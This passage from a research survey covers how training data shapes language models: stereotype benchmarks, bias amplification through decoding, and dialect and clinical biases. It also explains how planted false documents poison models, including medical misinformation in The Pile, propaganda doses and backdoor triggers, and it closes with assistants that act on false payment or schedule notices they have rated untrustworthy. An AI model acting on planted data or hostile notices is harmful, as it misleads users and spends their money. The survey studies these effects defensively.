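A score of 50% is also not always the right baseline. Yahia and colleagues tested OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, before any training. It scored 20.7% on the religion pairs in CrowS-Pairs and 56.9% on the gender pairs. An untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability, so these scores probably reflect accidents such as how many tokens each sentence splits into. After 20,000 training steps, the religion score had doubled to 41.4%. Training had moved the model a long way towards religious stereotypes, although the 41.4% alone would suggest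 that it leans against them.

Tests that ask questions have other problems. One BBQ question describes a janitor and a scientist talking about how they got their jobs, then asks which of them failed classes in high school. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. The 1- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models strongly favoured particular answer letters, both during pretraining and after post-training. Because BBQ spreads the stereotyped answers evenly across the letters, this preference can produce a bias score near zero in a model that fails the sentence tests.

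### How early the associations form

Yahia and colleagues ran these tests on more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model that developers save during training. Nearly all came from the OLMo 2 and Pythia families. In OLMo 2 1B, stereotype scores rose most steeply within the first 130,000 steps, or 6.82% of pretraining, and then levelled off. A separate run from the same starting point, with checkpoints every 1,000 steps, suggests that much of the change came even earlier. Its CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46.1% to 57.2% in 13,000 steps, less than 1% of the main run.

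The model's general command of language improved over the same period. Across checkpoints, the CrowS-Pairs score correlated at 0.89 to 0.96 with the model's skill at predicting the last word of a passage. This is weak evidence of a shared cause, because any two quantities that rise fast and then flatten will correlate strongly.

A comparison of individual test items is more convincing. For each one, the researchers took the word for the group, such as "Italy", and calculated its PMI in the training corpus with the stereotyped word ("lazy") and with the alternative ("diligent"). Words counted as occurring together if they were within 40 words of each other. After adjusting for word frequency and sentence length, the researchers found that a bigger gap between the two PMIs went with a stronger preference in the model, in both model families and on both tests. The link was absent in the untrained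 models and consistently significant from training step 2,000 onward.

This is still a correlation, since nobody changed the word counts and retrained the model. But it fits the experiment described earlier in which Kabir and colleagues added stereotyped sentences to Wikipedia text and saw scores rise.

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining, but the early plateau alone does not show this. Developers normally shuffle pretraining text, so the first 7% contains much the same word patterns as the rest. Once a model has learned the common patterns, more of the same text changes it little. Training on different text can still change it later, as continued pretraining on Chinese state media did to Llama 2.

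Chance also affects the scores. The researchers compared ten versions of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. Their overall CrowS-Pairs scores varied by 3.9 percentage points, but their scores on stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4. That category has only 72 sentence pairs, so the gap amounts to 14 pairs. A difference on one type of stereotype between two models trained once each can therefore be mostly due to chance, which also complicates the paper's comparison of 25 data recipes.

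### What post-training leaves in place

Stereotype scores barely changed during post-training. Yahia and colleagues also measured how strong the preference for stereotyped sentences was, using the average gap in log probability between each stereotyped sentence and its counterpart. For stereotypes about professions, the gap grew by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, and shrank by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. For stereotypes about race, it shrank slightly in all three models.

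To see whether the underlying machinery had changed, they added random noise to a model's internal representation of the group word, which disrupts the cue for the stereotype. They then restored the original values at one position and layer at a time and recorded how much of the preference came back. If $D$ is the preference for the stereotyped sentence, the share recovered is

$$\frac{D_{\text{restored}}-D_{\text{noisy}}}{D_{\text{original}}-D_{\text{noisy}}}$$

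The positions and layers that mattered were nearly the same before and after post-training. Copying values from a base model into its post-trained version restored the preference about as well as using the post-trained model's own values, and copying from the post-trained version into the base model also worked.

Removing the association directly is hard too. D'Souza switched off the neurons in GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 that best distinguished stereotyped from anti-stereotyped sentences. The models remained about as likely to produce stereotypes, so the neurons that can be used to detect a stereotype are evidently not always the ones that produce it.

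The models in the noise experiment had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the largest model Yahia and colleagues tested had 13 billion. Commercial models are much larger and go through far more post-training, so the result may not apply to them.

### How picking likely words exaggerates a split

A chatbot's text also depends on decoding, the procedure that picks each token from the model's probabilities. Plain sampling picks tokens in proportion to those probabilities. If 70% of a corpus's sentences about a job use "he" and 30% use "she", a model that has learned this split reproduces it.

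Most systems let the operator lower a setting called temperature, which makes the output more predictable. With temperature $T$, a token with probability $p_i$ has a new probability of

$$q_i=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 0.5, the exponent is 2, so probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.49 and 0.09. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives about 84% and 16%. Greedy decoding goes further and always takes the most likely token.

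| Share of the majority pronoun in the data | Plain sampling | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 0.5 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 57% | 60% | 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 77% | 84% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 96% | 99% | 100% |

Another common method, top-p sampling, keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them until their combined probability reaches a threshold such as 90%. If "he" and "she" were the only candidates, a 70/30 split would stay the same, but a 95/5 split would become 100/0.

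Decoding can therefore turn a slight preference for one word in the data into a nearly universal preference in the output, even when nothing went wrong in training. This arithmetic applies to a single choice between two words in an identical context. Real prompts vary, and earlier words such as a first name often determine the pronoun, so the effect on whole texts is harder to predict.

### From Dolma to OLMo

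Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, measured amplification in whole texts. They collected up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations from Dolma, the open corpus behind the first OLMo models, and counted gendered words such as "she", "husband" and "son" in the sentences that mentioned the job. Only 28 of the occupations appeared more with female words than with male ones, and homemaker had the highest female share, at 84.8%.

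They then gave OLMo 7B openings such as "On a typical day, the plumber" and sorted the continuations by gender, discarding any that contained both male and female words or neither. With two post-trained versions included, they generated over 3 million texts. Their measure of amplification was the average change in women's share,

$$\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o\in O}\left(G_o-D_o\right)$$

where $O$ is the set of occupations, $G_o$ is women's share of the generated texts about occupation $o$, and $D_o$ is their share in Dolma. For the base model it was −8.5 percentage points. Women lost most ground in farming, fishing and forestry (−15.7) and in installation and repair (−14.1), but they also lost 12.6 points among doctors, nurses and other healthcare practitioners. Cleaning was the only sector in which their share rose clearly, by 2.7 points. The model therefore did more than exaggerate each job's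 existing lean. It shifted almost everything towards men.

The researchers tried four decoding methods: plain sampling, a temperature of 0.7 and two that drop unlikely tokens. Decoding method and prompt type together accounted for less than 3% of the variation in women's share, so decoding is unlikely to have caused the overall shift towards men. It may still have made the gender split in individual jobs more lopsided. A setting that pushes nannies towards "she" and welders towards "he" could leave the average almost unchanged, and this kind of analysis would largely miss it.

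Post-training reversed the shift. Women's share was 10.5 points above its level in Dolma after tuning on example answers, and 27.1 points above after further tuning on preference data. The final model was about as far from an even split as Dolma, 25 points on average, but now mostly in women's favour. Some of the old pattern survived. Women gained 51 points in architecture and engineering, but only 10 in construction and 7 in installation and repair.

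Yahia and colleagues saw little change after post-training, but they tested a different generation of OLMo and measured something different. Post-training can teach a model to write "she" when a user asks for a profile of an engineer while leaving its ranking of two ready-made sentences almost unchanged. Some of the reversal Thaler and colleagues found may also come from the wording of their prompts, because they had to give the base model unfinished sentences and the post-trained models requests, such as to describe a specific person with the job. The example answers leaned male, with 61% male words in sentences about jobs, so copying them could not have produced a female majority.

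### Is it really amplification?

*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) cast doubt on similar claims about image generators. The study compared images from Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, with its training data, a collection of captioned web images called LAION. Most of the model's apparent amplification of gender stereotypes about occupations, which at first seemed considerable, disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences between the captions and their prompts. For example, LAION captions often state a person's gender, while the prompts did not.

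The way people write captions can lead a model to show fewer women than its training data does. Suppose a collection has 1,000 pictures of engineers. Of these, 800 have captions that don't mention gender, such as "an engineer at work", and 80 of the 800 show women. The other 200 captions state a gender, and 120 of them describe women, because people tend to mention what they find unusual. Women make up 20% of all the pictures but only 10% of those whose captions don't mention gender. A model prompted with "an engineer" may match the captions that resemble the prompt and show women in 10% of its pictures, half their share of the collection.

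The same problem may affect the result for OLMo. Dolma's sentences about plumbers include news reports, obituaries and remarks about plumbers' wives, and few of them resemble the opening of a story about a plumber's day. The rule for sorting texts could also matter. Suppose a text has two gendered words, each with an independent 70% chance of being male. Both are male 49% of the time and both are female 9% of the time. Discarding the mixed texts leaves a split of 84 to 16, the same split that a temperature of 0.5 would produce. Gendered words in a text about one person usually agree, so the real distortion would be smaller, but Thaler and colleagues applied this rule only to the model's output and not to the corpus. The base model clearly follows Dolma's pattern, but the 8.5-point figure is an uncertain measure of how much the model exaggerates it.

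Later work on images made the question easier to answer by using data with a known bias. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) trained image models on handwritten digits whose background colours were tied to particular digits, and on faces in which age was tied to gender. It found that the settings used to generate images can raise or lower bias without changing the trained model. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) compared models of different depths. Starting from the same random noise, shallow models drew members of a minority, such as blond men, where deeper ones drew members of the majority, such as blond women or men with darker hair. So amplification does happen in image generators, but its size depends on choices unrelated to the data.

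Some studies test only how well bias in the data predicts bias in the model. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) generated 100 images for each of many social categories and fitted a straight line relating the share of women in those images to the gender balance in LAION. A good fit shows that the model's bias tracks the data, but a model that doubled every imbalance would fit just as well as one that reproduced it exactly.

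### The part played by a model's design

Kabir and colleagues examined whether a language model's design affects its stereotype score. In their transformers, neither the number of layers nor the number of attention heads (the parts that weigh earlier words) had a significant relationship with the score. Without added stereotypes, models with sparse attention, which can ignore some words completely, averaged 44% to 49%, a few points above those with standard attention. That difference is small given how much scores vary between seeds.

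Their word-counting models look far more sensitive, because scores fell steeply as the word sequences grew longer. Kabir and colleagues interpret this as anti-stereotypical bias or instability, but much of it may come from the scoring. These models need a rule for sequences missing from their training data, as six-word sequences usually are. The simplest rule gives every word after such a sequence the same tiny probability, so two sentences of equal length will often tie, and the score counts a tie as a preference for the anti-stereotype. With a better rule, which falls back on shorter sequences, scores stayed between 48.8% and 49.8% whatever the length. Design affects the scores here mainly through how a model handles text unlike anything in its corpus.

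### When the user writes in a dialect

Word patterns in the data can also disadvantage some users. The corpora that Deas and colleagues examined contained very little African American Language (AAL). *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) followed dialect text through each stage of a model's lifecycle. It used 1,200 problems in mathematics, algorithms, logic and planning, each written in both standard American English and AAL (which Yang calls African American Vernacular English).

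The gap starts with tokenisation, which splits text into tokens. In a set of paired tweets, the African American Language (AAL) versions needed about 0.07 more tokens per word. To test whether this causes the later accuracy gap between the dialects, Yang gave nine models the problems letter by letter. The accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, so the way words split into tokens cannot be the main cause.

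Base models also had a higher loss on the AAL versions, by an average of 0.56 per token, which means they gave the typical token a little over half the probability it had in standard English. Yang then compared how each text would change a model's parameters if the model trained on it. On a scale where 1 means changes in the same direction, the two versions of one problem scored 0.35, while two unrelated problems in standard English scored 0.57. Deleting 15% of the letters from a standard text had almost the same effect as the dialect, at 0.36, so any unusual spelling can do this. In post-training, reward models gave higher scores to AAL on some tasks and to standard English on others.

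All eight models Yang tested had lower final accuracy on AAL. When the models reasoned step by step, GPT-5.5 solved 91.1% of the standard versions and 88.0% of the AAL ones, and the gaps ranged from 1.5 points for one Qwen model to 5.7 for a small Llama model. In a separate comparison, AAL lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while translation and random damage to the text lowered it by between 0.04 and 1.2, so unusual spelling alone does not explain the drop.

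A shortage of AAL in the training data would explain the higher loss and perhaps the lower accuracy. But Yang trained no models and so cannot identify where in training the problem arises. Testing the explanation would require training two models on corpora that differ only in how much AAL they contain.

### Opioids and the patient's ethnicity

In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) built HC4, a corpus of 89 billion tokens drawn mostly from biomedical papers. They trained three model designs separately on HC4 and on equal amounts of two general web corpora, SlimPajama and FineWeb, then compared the nine resulting models.

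They then took exam cases about patients in pain and used GPT-4o to write a neutral version and versions that named the patient's ethnicity, age or gender. For each group, they counted the drugs to which a model assigned a significantly higher probability than in the neutral case and subtracted the number to which it assigned a significantly lower one. A positive result counts as overprescription.

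Prescribing patterns clearly differed by training corpus. Models trained on HC4 tended to overprescribe when the case named an ethnicity, especially for American Indian or Alaska Native and Middle Eastern or North African patients. Models trained on web text tended to underprescribe opioids for Asian, Black and white patients. For elderly patients, the HC4 models leaned strongly towards fewer opioids and the web models towards more pain relief.

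The HC4 medical models leaned towards overprescribing for Black patients, so they do not seem to have absorbed doctors' prejudices. Research that Maslenkova and colleagues cite finds that Black patients receive too little pain relief, and that opioid prescriptions are more common among white, middle-aged, married patients. The web models underprescribed for white patients too, so those models may have been reacting to any mention of ethnicity. The researchers did not count how often each group appears near each drug in the three corpora, which might have explained the pattern.

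"Overprescription" here means more than in the neutral case, not more than the patient needs, and fewer opioids may be right for a frail 85-year-old. The measure also counts drugs regardless of the size of the shift. Each corpus had its own tokeniser, so the tokeniser changed along with the text. Design mattered too, as models trained on the same corpus often disagreed. Only one model was trained for each combination of corpus and design, so some of those differences could come from the random seed. The models have at most 179 million parameters, which makes them far smaller than any a hospital would use. Maslenkova and colleagues expect some of this sensitivity to fade in larger models but have not tested that.

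## How false documents become false answers and wrong decisions

A corpus that contains a falsehood usually contains the truth as well, and a model divides its probability between them. If 60 pages state that a drug is safe in pregnancy and 40 state that it isn't, then by the counting argument given earlier, a well-trained model should complete the sentence with "safe" about 60% of the time, whether or not the drug is safe.

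### When true and false statements compete

Errors do less harm when they differ from one another. Suppose 40 pages give the right year for a battle and 60 give wrong years, split evenly among ten different ones. A model that always picks its most likely answer will still give the right year, because no wrong year has more than 6% of the probability. If all 60 pages gave the same wrong year, the model would give that year instead.

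Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training adds any preference for the truth on top of this. The experiment trained small transformers from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The score was the correct solution's share of the probability,

$$s=\frac{p_0}{p_0+p_1+\dots+p_k}$$

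where $p_0$ is the probability of the correct solution and $p_1$ to $p_k$ are the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced. A model that only matched frequencies would score 50%. At 86 million parameters, the score was 59.0% when the errors were random. When a single false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem, it was 48.8%, or 49.3% among solutions of equal length. Training therefore gave the truth a modest advantage over scattered errors and none over a consistent falsehood. Frequency then decided the matter. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the models preferred its answer in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they preferred it in 90%.

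The contrast held in models of up to 3 billion parameters. Models trained on Wikipedia paragraphs also showed no preference for the true version over one in which "Japan" consistently replaced "France". The one exception was a false rule that made only the first multiplication in each problem wrong, where models showed some preference for the truth. Krestnikov cannot fully explain this exception.

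### Repetition, wording and rarity

*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports that repeating a text helps a model learn its content up to about 20 exposures. After that, performance levels off and then falls sharply because the model fits the exact wording too closely. Paraphrasing the text prevents this drop. How much paraphrases help with individual facts depends on the batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update to its parameters. A large batch contains so much other text that it dilutes what the model learns from the paraphrases, which may be why earlier experiments disagreed about whether paraphrasing helps.

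A model can also use a fact more easily when its training data words the fact in different ways. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared training on one repeated sentence with training on restatements, questions and answers, and implications of the same fact. Models trained on the varied versions answered new questions about the fact more accurately.

This suggests that a rumour is more dangerous than a copied press release. Developers can remove identical copies, but deduplication misses a rumour that thousands of people retell in their own words, and models learn a claim best when it is worded in many ways.

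*LMEnt* (2025) found that a model kept learning and forgetting facts throughout pretraining, and that it learned the largest share of them in the last 20,000 training steps. This is another reason to suspect that experiments with continued pretraining, where the false text comes last, overstate its effect.

Rarity matters because the same number of false pages makes up a larger share of the text on a rarely discussed subject. If a subject already has a million pages, a thousand false ones add up to 0.1% of the text, but if it has only a thousand, they make up half. A widely discussed illness has plenty of accurate text to outweigh a falsehood, while an obscure drug may have very little.

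### Medical falsehoods in The Pile

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, measured how little false text it takes to affect a model. They replaced part of The Pile, a popular open corpus, with machine-written articles that contradicted accepted medicine. According to the paper's supplement, they trained their own models, with 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters, although NYU Langone, the hospital system where they work, describes the targets as models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. The models completed simple prompts, such as the name of a condition followed by "treatment" or "risks". Reviewers who did not know which model had written a passage then judged whether it could harm a patient.

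Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens, or one in 100,000, with text from false articles was enough to make harmful passages more common in the model's output. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a later overview, puts the rise in harmful completions at 4.8%. The 0.001% is a share of the whole corpus, and the false articles made up a much larger share of the text on the medical topics they targeted. Most of the corpus's medical content comes from PubMed, an index of biomedical research, but a significant part comes from Common Crawl, which includes unvetted web pages.

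The corrupted models scored as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, which include questions on licensing exams and research abstracts. These benchmarks cover all of medicine, so they contain few questions on any one falsehood. The models' small size may also have helped hide the damage. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 31 billion tokens, probably does little better than guessing on a medical licensing exam, so its score has little room to fall.

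Alber and colleagues also built a check on the models' answers. GPT-4 breaks a passage into simple claims that each link two medical concepts, such as a drug and a disease it treats. The check looks for each claim in a knowledge graph, a database of 416,302 such links drawn from biomedical papers, and flags passages with claims it cannot match. It caught 91.9% of the harmful passages. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 85.7%. Together these figures imply that roughly one flagged passage in five was a false alarm. The check works on any model because it needs no access to the training data, but it would also flag true findings too new to be in the database.

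### How much false text is enough

Alber and colleagues trained models from scratch, whereas Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tested how easily new text overwrites a fact that a trained model already gets right. They continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 well-known facts. They paired each fact with a plausible false version, such as Marseille instead of Paris as the capital of France, and presented both in the style of encyclopedias, news, forums, social media and academic papers. They varied the share of the added text that was false.

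When 10% of the training text was false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50% the rate was 27% to 33%, and at 90% or more it was above 55%, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. Another 25% to 35% of answers matched neither version, and that proportion hardly changed. False answers made up roughly 10%, 43% and at least 80% of the remaining answers, close to the share of false text in training. This is roughly what the counting argument predicts, even though the models started with the right answers.

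Answers about individual facts tended to flip suddenly after long stretches without visible change. A gradual shift in probability could also produce this pattern, because an answer changes only when the false version becomes more likely than the true one. Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones. Churina and colleagues tested every fact at the same shares of false pages, so this result is compatible with obscure topics needing fewer false pages to reach a given share.

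The added text contained only these 52 facts, and by the end of training some models gave the false answer and then justified it with repetitive fragments. This repetition is a sign that the narrow training had damaged the models generally, so the percentages are a poor guide to the effect the same falsehoods would have in a broad corpus.

Larger models trained on more text can be at least as easy to sway as smaller ones. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text containing a small amount of material that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When that material made up 0.1% of the tokens, preference for the favoured company rose by 19 to 21 percentage points at every size. At 0.001%, it rose by 3.0 points in the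 smallest model and 11.2 in the largest. But the largest model also trained on 20 times as many tokens, so the same share meant 20 times as much slanted text.

Instruction tuning on clean examples then removed more of the effect from the larger models than from the smaller ones. At the 0.1% dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%. Commercial chatbots are larger and get far more post-training, so they might keep even less, but this experiment didn't test anything at that scale.

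Graf and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor stays about the same as models and corpora grow. A backdoor is a hidden response to a trigger phrase. If the trigger appears nowhere else in the corpus, the planted documents are the only evidence of what follows it, however large the corpus is. But a false claim about vaccines has to compete with all the other text about vaccines, which grows with the corpus. The number of documents needed to plant an ordinary falsehood may therefore not stay constant.

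### Planted falsehoods and ordinary errors

In all these experiments, researchers planted the false text. Most errors on the web weren't planted, but the training loss doesn't depend on why someone wrote a sentence.

Misremembered dates and typing mistakes vary from one document to the next, so they resemble Krestnikov's random errors, and models mostly learn the truth despite them. Popular misconceptions err in the same direction each time, and so do the scripted articles of state-coordinated media and the marketing pages of clinics, which chatbots sometimes cite. This material has the same effect as planted text, even when its writers didn't have language models in mind.

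The finding that consistent repetition can outweigh the truth should therefore apply to ordinary errors too. The measured effect sizes probably do not, because someone planting false documents can concentrate on one claim, choose a topic with little competing text and vary the wording, while honest mistakes usually have none of these advantages. Backdoor results apply least, since an ordinary error has no secret trigger.

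### Junk text and "brain rot"

Text can also be low-quality without being false. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether trivial social media posts make models worse at reasoning. The researchers continued pretraining four finished models on posts from Twitter (now X), then briefly instruction-tuned them.

They defined junk posts first by engagement and then by quality. The engagement definition classed posts as junk if they were under 30 tokens long and had more than 500 likes, replies and shares, and used posts over 100 tokens long with none as controls. For the quality definition, GPT-4o-mini separated sensational or superficial posts from better ones. The researchers also varied the share of junk for Llama 3 8B. The table gives that model's accuracy on school science questions, answered with step-by-step reasoning, and its overall score on tasks that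 require finding and combining information in a long text.

| Share of junk | Science, engagement definition | Science, quality definition | Long text, engagement definition | Long text, quality definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1% | 76.6% | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2% | 77.6% | 89.7 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3% | 77.3% | 80.0 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1% | 77.6% | 79.0 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2% | 67.7% | 71.0 | 86.2 |

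Without any of this training, the model scored 77.2% on the science questions and 93.9 on the long texts. Short, popular posts clearly hurt its performance, but they made almost no difference when they were 20% of the training data. Posts that GPT-4o-mini judged to be low-quality had little effect until they made up all of the training data.

The study's claims about personality are much weaker. The model's psychopathy score on a questionnaire rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on popular junk, but it also rose to 39.7 after training on the control posts. When junk was defined by quality, the score fell to 9.3 at 80% junk and rose to 46.1 at 100%. These swings look more like the result of an unstable measure than a steady effect of the data.

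Xing and colleagues argue that their results are more than "garbage in, garbage out", because their engagement-based definition of junk ignores what a post says and popularity had a harmful effect of its own. Science accuracy was 16.6 points lower with junk than with control posts when they selected posts by popularity alone, and 10.0 points lower when they selected by length alone.

The way the models failed suggests that much of the harm came from a new habit of answering without reasoning. After training on popular junk, the models gave no reasoning before 84% of their wrong answers, as might be expected after training on very short posts. Habit may not be the whole explanation, since instruction tuning on ten times as many examples still left science accuracy 17.3 points below the original model's. Criticism from a stronger model reduced skipped reasoning to about the usual level, though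 the stronger model may have supplied some of the reasoning itself.

### A card game that separates answers from decisions

Most tests of false training data only ask a model about the altered fact. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, also tested decisions that depend on the fact. They further trained two copies of each of eight models on sentences about capital cities. One copy got true sentences, and the other got the same number of false ones, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", in the same positions. The main comparison used 1,000 such sentences for each fact.

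In the card game that followed, eight cards show the true capital, the false capital from training, and six other cities, one per card. The model doesn't see the cards. It answers seven yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", and a fixed rule picks the card that best fits the answers, so the choice can change only if the answers do. Each card's pattern of correct answers differs from every other card's on four of the seven questions, so one mistake cannot change the choice.

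| Model | Prefers the false capital when asked directly, after false training | Game picks the false capital, after true → false training | Game picks the true capital, after true → false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
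| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

After training on false data, the models gave the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct answers, but their choices of it rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. They had learned to complete a sentence about France with "Berlin" but did not use that answer consistently elsewhere. This fits the finding that models have more trouble using a fact repeated in the same wording than one stated in varied wording, because Tian and Rizoiu used only five sentence patterns.

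Part of the gap comes from the game itself, in which the false card normally wins only if at least three of the four questions that separate it from the true card are answered in its favour. But there was also a gap on single questions, where the smallest Qwen model favoured the false capital's side 42.4% of the time after false training, compared with 27% to 29% after true training.

In several models, correct choices also fell by more than choices of the false answer rose. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, while its choices of the false capital rose by 10.3. A falsehood can cause an error that looks unrelated to it, because when some answers point to Paris and others to Berlin, the card that fits best may be Madrid.

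The opposite case, in which a model answers correctly but acts on the false fact, is more worrying for anyone who audits a model by asking it questions. With 500 false sentences per fact, the two smallest Qwen models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. Yet these cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the smallest model switched from the true capital to the false one, and 12 of the 18 such games for the next size up. After allowing for ordinary disagreement between truthfully trained models, the smallest model's decisions shifted about as often on facts it answered correctly as on facts it got wrong.

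Before the false training, the smallest model gave each token of the true capital, on average, nearly 100 million times the probability it gave each token of the false one. After the training, that ratio was about 1.2 for the facts that still passed the direct test, which recorded a correct answer in both cases.

The doses were very high. In the two smallest models, false sentences made up about 35% of the training text at the 1,000-sentence dose and came at the end of training. The experiment shows that a direct question can fail to reveal a change in a model's decisions, but it does not measure how often that happens in models trained on ordinary web text.

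### Correcting the fact

Tian and Rizoiu then tried to repair the damage in Qwen2.5 1.5B. More training on unrelated text did not help, and in one experiment it raised the number of answers that began with the false capital from 121 to 146 out of 165.

Training on the true facts worked much better on direct questions. It restored a preference for the true capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons in models where the false sentences had replaced the true ones. In the card game, however, these models picked the true capital only 10.8% of the time, slightly less than the 12.5% expected by chance. Models that received the same correction but had never seen the false sentences picked it 88.4% of the time.

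Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restores the fact but not the decisions that depend on it. But their appendix shows that the falsely trained models picked the true capital 81% to 94% of the time before the correction, so the correction damaged decisions that had mostly been right. Afterward, the models chose the false capital in only 25 of 825 games, and they answered "true" about half the time whatever the right answer was. They seem to have lost the ability to answer this kind of question, perhaps because two opposite rounds of training on the same sentences disrupted it.

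The result also depends on how the false text entered the training data. When the false sentences appeared alongside the true ones, as they would on the web, instead of replacing them, game accuracy after correction was 82.7%, down from 88.8%. Correction worsened decisions even in Llama and Gemma models that had never trained on falsehoods, so it is unclear from those runs whether the false text caused the damage.

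In one small test, the researchers put the true fact in the prompt instead. A corrected model then made the right choice in all 55 games, up from 43. If that result holds more widely, retrieving a reliable source may be a safer remedy than retraining, at least for claims that someone knows are false.

### The bushfire story

Real misinformation usually includes a story as well as a factual claim. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 people for arson. The police had actually reported taking legal action against 183 people for various fire-related offences, and charging 24 people over fires they allegedly lit on purpose.

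Tian and Rizoiu trained nine copies of a small model, identified in the appendix as Qwen2.5 1.5B: three on the false posts, three on corrected versions and three on neutral text. The 100 false passages made up 1.76% of the added training text, a much smaller share than in the card game. They then asked each copy for 12 summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Copies trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Ten of the 12 prompts never mentioned arson, and 13 of the 15 assertions came in response to those ten.

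Only seven of the 15 answers gave the false figure, 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the answers. To find out whether the number or the wording led to the false claim, the researchers varied them separately. Passages that described "arrests for arson" led to the claim in 58.3% of answers even when they gave the correct number, 24. Passages that gave 183 but described charges never led to it.

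The model was bad at numbers whatever it trained on. The researchers asked how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires, then checked whether the answer exceeded 50 or 100, as a decision rule might. The true figure, 24, exceeds neither. By the end of training, copies trained on the false posts had nearly stopped answering 183, but they often answered 133 instead. Of their 96 checks, 86 were wrong, compared with 68 after training on neutral text and 48 after training on the corrected posts. The false posts led to more errors, but no copy ended up answering 24.

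These results come from one rumour and only three copies per condition, and the copies varied a good deal. Two of 12 answers from one copy trained on the false posts stated that arrests had been made, compared with eight of 12 from another.

### Training models to doubt false notices

A different remedy is to teach a model to resist false claims it encounters while working. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that can send messages, make payments, fill in web forms and update calendars. The falsehoods were in the prompt, not the training data. The researchers wrote 196 false notices, such as payment requests or announcements of schedule changes, each with a genuine counterpart. Five models first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7 and were then asked to act on it.

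The models often acted on notices they had just rated as untrustworthy. When they rated a false notice 3 or lower, they still took the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. Some of these errors are understandable, because a false notice about a changed meeting place may contain no sign that it is false, and the user had asked the assistant to act on it. Harmful actions rose by another 15 percentage points on average when the researchers left out the rating step, so asking the models for a rating offered some protection.

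A simple warning in the prompt also cut harmful actions by Gemini 3.6 Flash from 29% to 7%, but the share of genuine requests that the model carried out fell from 89% to 48%.

The researchers then fine-tuned two models to refuse 249 false notices and to take the action requested in 249 genuine ones. For comparison, they trained other copies only on genuine notices. They tested all the models on 204 real scams and false claims and 203 genuine requests.

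| Model and test | Acted on false notices, before training | Acted on false notices, after genuine examples only | Acted on false notices, after both kinds | Completed genuine requests, after genuine examples only | Completed genuine requests, after both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, rating first | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% | 99.5% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no rating | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
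| Gemma 2 9B, rating first | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% | 99.3% | 83.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, no rating | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

Training on genuine notices alone made both Llama and Gemma more likely to obey false ones, even though every example was accurate, because obeying was always right in the training data. Adding false notices reversed this, but the version that best protected Gemma also made it fail to carry out about one genuine request in six. Without the rating step, these failures nearly disappeared, but much of the protection was lost too. Llama's improvement without that step also varied so much across three training runs that it could be due to chance.

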